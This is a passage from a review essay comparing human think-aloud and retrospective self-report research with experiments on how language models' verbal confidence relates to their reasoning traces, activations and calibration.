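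Most later attempts to repeat the insight result have not fully reproduced it. Thinking aloud had no such effect on three well-known puzzles about water lilies, socks and coins. In another experiment, people who thought aloud were behind until past the halfway point but had caught up by the end of the time allowed. Thinking aloud would produce that pattern if it slowed people down without changing the steps they went through. Slowing explains the original result less easily, because Schooler and colleagues found that people who solved a problem while thinking aloud took no longer than those who solved it silently. Byrd and colleagues cite evidence that speaking can help people find a word that goes with three others, such as "tree" with "apple", "family" and "house". This task also depends on an idea coming to mind. Thinking aloud may well impair performance on some insight problems, but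 the evidence doesn't support a general rule that it does.

### Predicting choices from what people say

Most of these experiments were small because transcribing and coding speech by hand is slow. Software now does much of that work. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, collected 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices from people deciding between risky options. A language model that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than neural networks or classic theories of decision-making did. It also needed only a few examples to generalize from one person to another. The researchers conclude that the speech contains information that the choices alone do not.

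Their earlier paper, *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024), shows how large the gain can be. In one experiment, 72 students made 19 choices each and spoke their thoughts before pressing a button. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices with the transcript and 51.1%, about the same as a coin toss, with only the question. But someone who is about to press a button may well say which one. "I'll take the sure thing" makes the choice easy to predict and reveals very little about how the person arrived at it. The classic theories had to predict choices without the transcripts, using the options and the choices people made on other trials.

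In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem. They had a language model write short programs, each a hypothesis about how one person turns payoffs and probabilities into a choice. In one condition the model was given only the person's choices, and in the other it was also given the transcripts. They scored the programs on ten choices that were not in the prompt, so a decision announced in a transcript could not reveal the answer. Adding transcripts led to a better-fitting program for 59.7% of the 72 people. For 69.4%, it changed the type of program that fit best, often to one that calculates an overall value for each option before comparing them.

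The improvement in fit is real but modest. The change of type is harder to interpret because this kind of search can produce different results when rerun, which may account for some of the 69.4%. Still, the result suggests that what people say aloud can help distinguish between explanations that fit their choices about equally well.

None of this shows whether speaking changed the choices. If thinking aloud made someone more cautious, both their words and their choice would become more cautious, and the transcript would predict the choice just as well. Testing this would require a group that chose in silence, but everyone in the 2024 experiments spoke. The larger experiment used gambles from an existing collection, so researchers could compare its choices with those of people who had faced the same gambles in silence, though the two groups might differ in other ways. *Motivating Risky Choices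 Increases Risk Taking* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Spadoni, 2020) gives a reason to check. In its online experiment, participants who were asked to justify their choice in writing before making it took more risk than a control group. However, justifying a choice is a different task from saying whatever comes to mind.

### When people have to give reasons

The best-supported finding in this literature is that those two requests have different effects. In the studies that Fox and colleagues pooled, people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence, while plain thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance.

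Giving reasons doesn't always help. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tasted and rated several strawberry jams. Those who only rated the jams agreed quite well with professional tasters. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the professionals, but their ratings did match their reasons. The writing had probably changed what they preferred, or at least how they judged it, so the match between reasons and ratings could make their reports seem more accurate than they were.

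When speaking changes how people solve puzzles that reward planning, they tend to do better. Gagné and Smith's 1962 experiment, which Ericsson and Simon discuss, used the Tower of Hanoi, in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Some participants had to state a reason for each move while they practised with two to five disks. They solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves, and later did much better on a six-disk version, which takes at least 63 moves. Gagné and Smith thought the instruction had forced people to think.

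Wilder and Harvey followed this up in 1971 by asking one group to state their reasons aloud and another to state them silently to themselves. Both groups did equally well, and both needed fewer moves than people given no such instruction. The benefit therefore came from working out the reasons, whether or not people spoke them. The reasons people gave also reflected a more deliberate way of playing than they would have used unprompted.

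## Human experiments on reports given afterwards: memory or reconstruction?

Researchers can avoid interrupting a task by asking people afterwards what they thought or why they acted as they did. But people who can't remember usually answer anyway. They may reconstruct an answer, and this may feel to them just like remembering.

### Stockings, detergents and hints

The classic case for reconstruction is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. In a larger study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favored the one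 on the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with the smell of the clothes.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. Some had learned "ocean-moon", which the researchers hoped would make them say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the average frequency of the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

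Some of them may have been right about why they said "Tide". If 10% would have said it anyway, about half of those who said it after learning the word pair would have done so without the pair, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge a version of this problem. They also acknowledge that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Asking more directly did not make the students' reports much more accurate. About a third then agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number who had been influenced. The result ranged from zero to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported one than the estimate.

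An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson retell, shows how further questioning can produce correct answers that may not come from memory. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within about 45 seconds they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. At first they said things like "It just dawned on me." After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. But Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

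### Observers who never took part

These mistakes don't show where people's explanations come from. A person might misremember, or remember correctly but prefer not to say. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people instead use theories shared within their culture to judge what would plausibly cause behavior like theirs. If so, someone who only hears a description of the experiment should give much the same answers.

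Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about a fictional applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five factors, including whether the file described her as attractive, praised her academic record or said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each factor had affected each rating. Since different participants read different versions, the researchers could calculate how much each factor had actually shifted the average rating. A second group, the observers, never saw a file and answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

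The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Participants' reports compared with observers' predictions | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

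The participants described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but they could have done so without observing their own thinking. The observers had no such thinking to observe, and their predictions still correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Both groups could have relied on the common belief that good grades make a person seem intelligent. The comparison with observers supports reconstruction more strongly than the participants' mistakes do, because reconstruction from common beliefs would explain both the accurate reports and the inaccurate ones.

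For the other three ratings, participants and observers were about equally inaccurate. A tie at this level shows less, because two groups can both score near zero for unrelated reasons. If the five factors hardly affected how much people liked the applicant, for example, the "actual effects" would be mostly noise that even perfect self-knowledge couldn't match. These rows are informative because of the middle column, which shows that participants tended to make the same mistakes as observers. Even that evidence is weak, since each correlation rests on only five points, one for each factor. A correlation that rests on so few points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and those for sympathy and flexibility do not.

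For the intelligence judgment, observers scored 0.98, which left participants almost no room to do better, so any private knowledge the participants had could not have shown up. A more revealing test would use a judgment on which observers do moderately well.

Nisbett and Wilson nevertheless drew a useful rule from the experiment, which is that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the predictions of observers who have a general description of the situation. Researchers apply much the same rule when they compare a language model's self-report with an outside reader's guess.

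### Replies to the observer comparison

Ericsson and Simon replied that many of the causes Nisbett and Wilson asked about had never been in anyone's memory. A shopper may have thought "this pair feels smoother" and could report that. But probably no shopper thought "I prefer this pair because it is on the right", and a researcher can discover the effect of position only by comparing the choices of many shoppers. People's failure to report an influence they never noticed is therefore weak evidence about whether they can remember the thoughts they did have. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify the answers people gave, since they could have said that they didn't know.

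Nisbett and Wilson accept part of this. They agree that people know privately what they were attending to, what they felt and what they intended, which they call knowledge of content, as opposed to process. They add that when people explain their own behavior better than an observer could, they draw on this private content. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the position can't be falsified, and the objection seems fair here. If Nisbett and Wilson attribute every accurate explanation to a good theory or to private content, it is hard to see what result would count against them.

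Smith and Miller also criticized the statistics. They reanalyzed the job-application data and concluded that the participants clearly did have access to their mental processes. Averaging can hide such access. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the participants like the applicant more and the other half less, and each participant reports her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect will both be close to zero, so an observer who predicts no effect will look as accurate as participants who knew exactly how they had reacted. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody can tell how the coffee affected her own rating.

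Other researchers have had clinical psychologists or stockbrokers judge many cases each, then calculated how much weight each individual expert gave to each piece of information and compared it with the weight the expert claimed to have given. Nisbett and Wilson concede that almost all these studies found at least some correspondence. They suspect that the experts were reciting rules from their training and could have stated the same weights before judging any cases. To test this, they suggest asking experts beforehand for their weights, or for the weights a colleague would use, and counting only how much more accurate the later self-report is.

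*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's results do not hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues from which people guess what an experimenter expects them to say. It also argues that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of access. The two groups might agree because both give the expected answer, or because the participants remember correctly and the observers guess correctly. The comparison therefore shows that shared theories would have been enough to produce the reports. The mistakes the two groups shared make it likely that many reports did come from such theories, but some participants may also have remembered something.

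### Explaining a choice one did not make

An experimenter who knows what each person chose doesn't need to rely on averages. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was constantly cited but nobody was continuing its research, and they took it up with a card trick. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they hadn't chosen.

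Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) summarize two experiments in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* In the first, 120 people made fifteen choices each, and the experimenter swapped the chosen photograph in three of them. People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and 26% counting those they mentioned only later. In the second, with 80 people, the total was 27.5%. When people missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, a result known as choice blindness. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) describe these reasons as sincere and often convincing, and note that researchers frequently classify them as confabulation.

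Johansson and colleagues also compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of genuine ones and found no significant difference in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion. They concluded that even when nothing had been swapped, people were describing what they believed they had done. That conclusion goes further than the result allows, because someone holding a photograph can answer "why did you choose her?" by describing whatever is attractive in it. Such answers would sound alike whether or not the person could have remembered more.

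Some people may also notice a mismatch and not mention it. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less competent. People also report fewer mismatches after a delay. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) tested this with one kind of face-recognition decision. When participants saw the wrong face straight away, 32–35% of swaps went unremarked at the time, and at most 6% still did once doubts voiced afterwards were counted. With a delay of 48 hours, those figures rose to 68% and 39%. Choice blindness is strong evidence that people can produce fluent reasons without a memory to support them, but how often it occurs depends a good deal on the setting.

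### What people forget and what they add

Asking people for a reason invites them to theorize. A fairer test of memory is to ask them immediately afterwards what they were thinking. Russo and colleagues used this test in their experiment with anagrams, gambles, mental addition and visual patterns. In some conditions, students solved the problems silently and then told the experimenter what they had been thinking. In one version they could see only their own answer as they spoke, and in another they could see the original problem again.

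Students who had only the answer to go on reported much less than students who had thought aloud. They made 25% fewer statements for addition and 74% fewer for the visual patterns, with the other two tasks in between. For addition, they left out 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the late ones. For the gambles, they left out about half the early steps and none of the late ones. So within seconds of finishing a calculation, people had forgotten most of its early steps.

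Seeing the problem again brought many statements back, perhaps by improving recall, but the addition results suggest that students may have been solving the problem again. Students who thought aloud made 10.1 statements per problem on average, and those who reported afterwards with the sum in view made 13.3. (Russo and colleagues describe this as a 32% decrease, but the counts in their table go up.) Students looking at three numbers can easily redo the sum and describe the second calculation as if it were the first. Russo and colleagues infer that fabrication of this kind was substantial, though they had no direct way to count it. They could only compare the later reports with what students said while thinking aloud, which had itself made addition less accurate. Some of the extra statements may describe real steps that students adding aloud were too busy to mention.

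Eye-tracking offers a more independent check, and the results are more encouraging. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) reviews studies in which people try out a website or other product and comment on it either during the test or afterwards. In one study, 88% of the screen elements that people mentioned afterwards matched those they had looked at, 9% were misstatements, and 3% were fabrications, meaning elements that the person had not looked at. However, people in such tests often watch a recording of what they did while they comment, which gives them far more evidence of what they did than the answer to a sum does. The check also covers only what people looked at, so a user who correctly recalls looking at the search box could still be wrong about why.

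Hertzum combined 29 studies containing 42 comparisons between the two methods. People who commented afterwards gave more explanations, described more problems and made more suggestions for the design. All of this is useful to a designer, but the explanations are the hardest part to verify. Eye movements can't confirm them, and they are the kind of statement that Nisbett and Wilson's results give most reason to doubt.

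### A long interview about a short choice

Nisbett and Wilson left open whether people could be accurate under some conditions. They wrote that ruling this out would require steps such as interrupting people in the middle of a process or coaching them in introspection. Petitmengin and colleagues tried something close to coaching. They repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students, using the same photographs, but followed one of each student's three swapped choices with a long interview. This is probably the closest human counterpart to having a language model write at length before it reports on itself.

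When a choice was swapped and no interview followed, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph at once and asked the student to look at it carefully and say why they had chosen it. Before an interview, the experimenter put the photograph face down. The interviewer then asked the student to return mentally to the moment of choosing, hearing the question again and seeing the two faces as they had first appeared. Further questions went through the choice step by step, asking what the student had looked at first, how they had looked at it and what happened next. The interviewer never asked why, and if the student began to justify the choice or to generalize, the interviewer led them back to the moment itself. After 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the photograph over.

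Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview (20 of 25) and 33% without one (16 of 48). The paper's counts of trials vary slightly, but not enough to matter. The totals include some doubtful cases, in which a student picked out the swapped photograph only after learning about the trick. The gap is about as large, at 68% against 19%, if we count only students who noticed at once or who later identified the photograph clearly and without prompting. A half-hour wait should have made the faces harder to remember, so the interview must have helped preserve or recover the memory.

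The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and hoped students would notice. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the student had already made the choice, and that the transcripts contain no hints about the faces. That addresses spoken hints, but an interviewer can also suggest through tone or manner that something is worth noticing. And after half an hour of questions about one photograph, a student might well inspect it more suspiciously than usual when it is turned over.

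The interviews also produced far longer reports, averaging 2,900 words against 208. Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the better detection to the repeated instruction to recall the faces and the moment of choosing, rather than to the students saying more. They attribute the extra detail to the number of questions. They think the ordinary participants hadn't forgotten the face either, but never tried to remember it because they had a photograph in front of them and a "why" question to answer. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the interview changed the length, the type of question and the position of the photograph together. An interview of the same length that kept asking "why" would help to separate their effects.

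Noticing the swap shows that a student remembers a face. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the students' descriptions of how they chose must also have come from reliable memories. Some of these descriptions are very detailed. Students spoke of laying one face over the other like a tracing, or of imagining how a woman would react if they said hello. Yet the choices that led to interviews took 2.9 seconds on average, so the typical report contains about a thousand words for each second of deciding. The decision times do independently support one part of the descriptions. Choices that students described as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, and those they described as difficult had taken 4.5 seconds.

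### When an interviewer insists on an answer

Other long interviews have made people's memories worse. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments in which people had to answer questions that had no true answer. In the first, from 1998, children and college students watched a nine-minute film clip and then answered questions about it, including some about things that never happened in the clip. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the other answered only when certain. In a later test, people who had been made to guess were more likely to remember their invented answers as part of the film.

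The combined results confirm that forced guessing leads to false memories. Individual experiments suggest that the effect is stronger when the interviewer responds to a guess with something like "That's right". People can even come to remember whole events they made up. In one experiment, participants saw a camp counselor lose her balance and fall. The interviewer falsely told them that someone had played a prank on her, and made them say who had done it and how. A week later they showed little sign of a false memory, but after eight weeks they remembered the prank as real.

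Riesthuis and colleagues advise some caution, because the effect appeared mainly in experiments that compared each person's memory under different conditions and was less clear in those that compared separate groups. The question itself may also cause part of the effect. For example, "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" implies that there was a logo, whatever the witness answers.

In the forced interviews, people had nothing to recall, and the interviewer supplied a false premise and insisted that they build on it. This is the clearest difference from Petitmengin and colleagues' interviews, where the questions supplied no information about the faces and the students had seen a face they could try to recall. Permission to say "I don't know" seems to matter less than one might expect. Riesthuis and colleagues found that people who were free to decline but chose to invent an answer formed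 more false memories than people who were forced to invent one.

The two kinds of interview also overlap. "What do you look at first?" assumes that the student looked at one thing before another, and "How did you know that you had made your choice?" assumes that there was a moment of knowing. A student who remembers the face but not these details of the choice can still answer, and the interviewer will then ask for finer detail. Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements. The recordings could show whether a student looked first at the picture on the left, but not whether she chose it because the woman seemed friendly.

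## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons before stating its confidence

The interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues changed more than the length of people's reports. An experiment on a language model can come closer to changing only length, because the software can cut a reasoning trace short after any number of tokens or make the model continue when it would have stopped.

Most of these experiments compare the model's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, so they measure calibration and test only indirectly whether the stated confidence describes the model's internal state.

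### How researchers score a stated confidence

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or ROC area, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones with 90% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in four and the lower in one, and one pair is tied. The ROC area is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random confidences would average 0.5, and a model whose right answers all had higher confidence than its wrong ones would score 1. Halving all five confidences would leave the ROC area unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

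Expected calibration error measures whether the numbers are at the right level. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Suppose a model says "95%" for 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and "65%" for 40 answers, of which 24 are right. The gaps between its stated confidence and its accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the same model had said "69%" every time, its calibration error would have been zero, because 69 of the 100 answers were right. But its ROC area would have been 0.5, so nobody could have used the number to decide which answers to check.

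Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, so the model doesn't have to state a confidence. The researcher has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. For the painter, six answers of "Ghent" and four of "Bruges" give 0.97 bits, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47 bits, and ten identical answers give zero. High entropy suggests that the model's preferred answer may be wrong, and a researcher can calculate a ROC area for this measure too.

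### Making a model keep reasoning

Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model, on 270 questions, about half factual and half mathematical. They prompted the model to give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. They also set a budget of reasoning tokens for each run. If the model stopped reasoning before using the full budget, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget ran out, the software ended the reasoning and made the model answer.

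Without any reasoning, the model got about 40% of the questions right and its stated confidence had a ROC area of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63% and the ROC area to 0.80. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

The researchers also calculated semantic entropy from ten short answers that the model gave to each question without reasoning. The ten answers total about 220 tokens, so the table compares them with a single reasoning trace of about the same length. For semantic entropy, "accuracy" means how often the most common of the ten answers is correct.

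| Questions and method | Accuracy | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual, 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual, semantic entropy | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical, 200 tokens of reasoning | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematical, semantic entropy | 25% | 0.86 |

On the factual questions, reasoning hardly changed accuracy, but the model became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so the improvement in its confidence was not just a result of better answers. The mathematical questions are less revealing because reasoning changed many of the answers. The later confidence was therefore about a different set of answers, which makes the two ROC areas hard to compare.

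A trace that Podolak and Verma reproduce suggests how this might work. Asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is, the model writes that it is probably in Cambridge, considers Oxford, rejects it because the museum there is the Ashmolean, and answers "Cambridge" with 95% confidence. On a harder question, it might not have ruled out the alternative, and could then have stated lower confidence. Podolak and Verma think that a model generally has to write out its possible answers before it can estimate its uncertainty, much as a researcher has to collect ten answers before calculating semantic entropy.

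### A second model reads the trace

If that is right, someone who sees only the trace should be able to work out the model's confidence. Podolak and Verma used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as this outside reader. It first listed the possible answers that came up in the whole trace, then read the trace and predicted which one DeepSeek would give as its final answer. The researchers measured the reader's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities it assigned to those answers.

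With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the area under the ROC curve was 0.841 for the reader's measure and 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57 (ignoring its sign, since high entropy goes with low confidence). Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal can be read from the trace, and that there is "no latent uncertainty information available for the model" before it reasons.

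The two scores are almost equal, but the two measures may still detect different errors. If DeepSeek's confidence and the reader's entropy were related only because each tracked correctness this well, their correlation would be roughly 0.3 under simple assumptions about their distributions. The correlation of 0.57 shows that they share more than that, but it is well below what two measurements of the same quantity should give. Under the same assumptions, combining the two would give a ROC area of nearly 0.9. The paper doesn't report such a combination, and a gain could come either from information DeepSeek had but didn't write down or from information in the trace that GPT-4o-mini didn't use. Rounding could also weaken the correlation, since models tend to state confidence in steps of 5%.

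The reader, GPT-4o-mini, may also have used information from outside the trace. It probably knows the answers to many of these questions. Although it was instructed to predict DeepSeek's answer and not give its own, its probabilities may still have shifted toward the answer it believed. The list of options could also have revealed whether DeepSeek was right, because it had to include both the correct answer and DeepSeek's final answer. These were the same option when DeepSeek was right, so the reader had one more option to spread its probabilities over when DeepSeek was wrong. Testing a reader with only the question and the list of options would have shown how much it could predict without the trace.

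The experiment shows that a long trace contains a lot of information about whether the answer is right, and probably most of the information DeepSeek used. It does not show that DeepSeek had no usable confidence before it started to write, because its immediate reports on factual questions had a ROC area of 0.66, modestly but clearly above chance. The area for all questions together, 0.56, is lower than for either kind separately because it also counts pairs of one factual and one mathematical answer. The model must have done badly on those pairs, perhaps because it was too sure of its quick answers to mathematical questions.

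The best counter-evidence in the paper is semantic entropy, which reached 0.88 over all questions using only answers the model gave without reasoning. The model's output probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about its likely errors before it wrote a trace, even though the model couldn't express this information when asked for a number straight away. Podolak and Verma come close to this view when they suggest that future work should expose "the uncertainty already latent in these models".

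### Confidence in the activations before any reasoning

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it had written anything, and trained a probe on them to predict whether the answer would be right. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and it predicted success better than the confidence the models stated in advance. The probe's score tended to be low when a model answered "I don't know", which suggests that the activation pattern it detects has some connection with what the model says.

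Similar probes work on other tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests. Its ROC area was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. So even when a model states its confidence badly, a simple formula may be able to extract a much better estimate from its activations.

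But a probe on the question can only predict how the model tends to do on similar questions. If the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the activations before the first token are identical, so the probe gives both answers the same score. *CALIBER* (2026), which proposes a method for training confidence, explicitly distinguishes confidence before reasoning that the model can solve the question from confidence after reasoning that this particular answer is right.

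*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that runs each token through the same layers several times. A probe on activations from before the model stated its answer predicted correctness better than a simple text-based predictor did, by 0.131 in ROC area. But among answers to the same question, the advantage shrank to 0.044, which could easily be chance. Much of what such probes detect may be the difficulty of the question.

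Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probed a model's activations before it began reasoning and varied how much it then reasoned. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, and took the majority of five answers to each mathematical question. As effort went from low to high, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the ROC area of a probe predicting whether the model would answer correctly fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One reason may be that a long trace can correct an attempt that would otherwise fail, or introduce an error into one that would have succeeded, and the activations at the start don't determine which will happen. If so, some of what the model can report after a long trace did not exist when the trace began. However, the evidence is mixed, because a more flexible probe scored 0.79 at low effort and 0.76 at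 high effort, with a dip in between. There were also fewer wrong answers to learn from at high effort.

None of these probes shows that the model uses the information when it states a number. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by changing the model's activations and observing the effect on its stated confidence. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and told it to give a confidence rating without reasoning. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and the instructions for the rating.

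When the researchers added a pattern associated with high confidence to the activations at the line break, the model gave higher ratings, and adding the opposite pattern lowered them. The same changes one token later had no effect. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations from a conversation in which the model had been confident with those from one in which it had been unsure. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. To control for the disruption that any swap causes, they also swapped activations between two confident conversations.

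They then used a shorter prompt and blocked attention between particular tokens. Preventing the token that produces the rating from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control condition. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it finishes writing it, before the instructions have mentioned confidence, and to retrieve that evaluation when it gives the rating. Since the report changed while the text stayed fixed, this is good evidence of access in the sense used here, and that access required no reasoning trace.

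The state the model can access is probably not the one that produced the answer. Six summaries of the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. A probe explained about 20% of the variation just before the answer and about 75% at the line break. Changing the activations before the answer had no effect on the rating. In the painter example, the model would write "Ghent", judge how well it fits the question, and report that judgment rather than the original 60-to-40 split. It might judge an answer that someone else had written in much the same way.

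Kumaran and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Magistral Small, a Mistral reasoning model that wrote a trace before answering. Information about the eventual rating increased along the trace and was greatest at its last token. Disrupting the activations at the line break no longer changed the rating, perhaps because the model could get the same information from tokens in the trace. The increase along the trace fits the rise in ROC area that Podolak and Verma found, but it doesn't show where the information came from. Later activations would predict the rating better whether the model was using stored activations or accumulating information from what it had written.

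Training can narrow the gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewards a model with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. After this training, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers. The main changes were in the late layers, which suggests that the training improved how the model turned an existing signal into words. If so, a long trace and a short course of training may both work partly by helping the model put that signal into words.

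### Which parts of a trace help

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same base models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models had better-calibrated confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The paper's tables give identical figures on all six sets for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, which is probably a copying error. Leaving one of them out gives 27 of 30.)

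Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as in how much they write. Qwen3 is useful here because the same weights can run with or without a long trace. In a separate test where models chose a phrase such as "Highly likely" instead of a number, Qwen3 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.778 on trivia questions with its long trace and 0.673 without it. The trace also cut its calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079, while raising its accuracy by less than three percentage points. Yoon and colleagues also showed ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's output and asked them to reason in the same way. Their confidence estimates also improved, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on special training.

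To see when the improvement happens, they cut traces off at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence rating each time. They used factual questions, on which accuracy changes little as the trace gets longer. Calibration improved steadily along the traces of reasoning models. Ordinary models, which wrote shorter and more direct explanations, showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse, so having more text before the rating is evidently not enough to improve calibration.

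They then edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Podolak and Verma also used. In one version, they removed the closing passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, they used GPT-4.1 to remove everything that didn't support the final answer, such as rival answers and second attempts. The table shows the results for trivia questions.

| What the model had written before its rating | ROC area | Calibration error |
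|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.782 | 0.042 |
| Trace without the passage about confidence | 0.763 | 0.063 |
| Trace with only the support for the final answer | 0.734 | 0.161 |
| No trace | 0.689 | 0.150 |

Most of the benefit came from thinking about the question, and the passage about confidence contributed little. If the model needed time to examine its own state, one might expect that passage to have been the most useful part.

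Removing the detours from the reasoning trace nearly quadrupled the calibration error, although the model got about as many questions right as before. The edited trace was a one-sided case for the final answer, and the model rated its confidence accordingly. This is some of the clearest evidence that models infer their confidence from text, because changing the text changed the rating. It isn't conclusive, because deleting words also removes their activations, and the model may have relied on activations stored when it considered a rival answer.

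Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait" to make reasoning models continue after they had stopped, but this did not reliably improve calibration. Podolak and Verma found that it did help on factual questions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of Podolak and Verma's gain came in the first few hundred tokens, which a reasoning model would often write anyway. Their prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence. They report further gains well beyond those first few hundred tokens, but with only 126 factual questions, it is hard to be sure these are real.

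### When more reasoning makes a model too confident

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that reasoning models become more overconfident when they reason more. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on five sets of questions.

Their average results are more favourable to reasoning than that conclusion suggests. Across all the questions, accuracy rose and calibration error fell with more effort. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points between low and high effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5 points. The exception was SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts and where accuracy rose slightly but calibration error rose considerably more.

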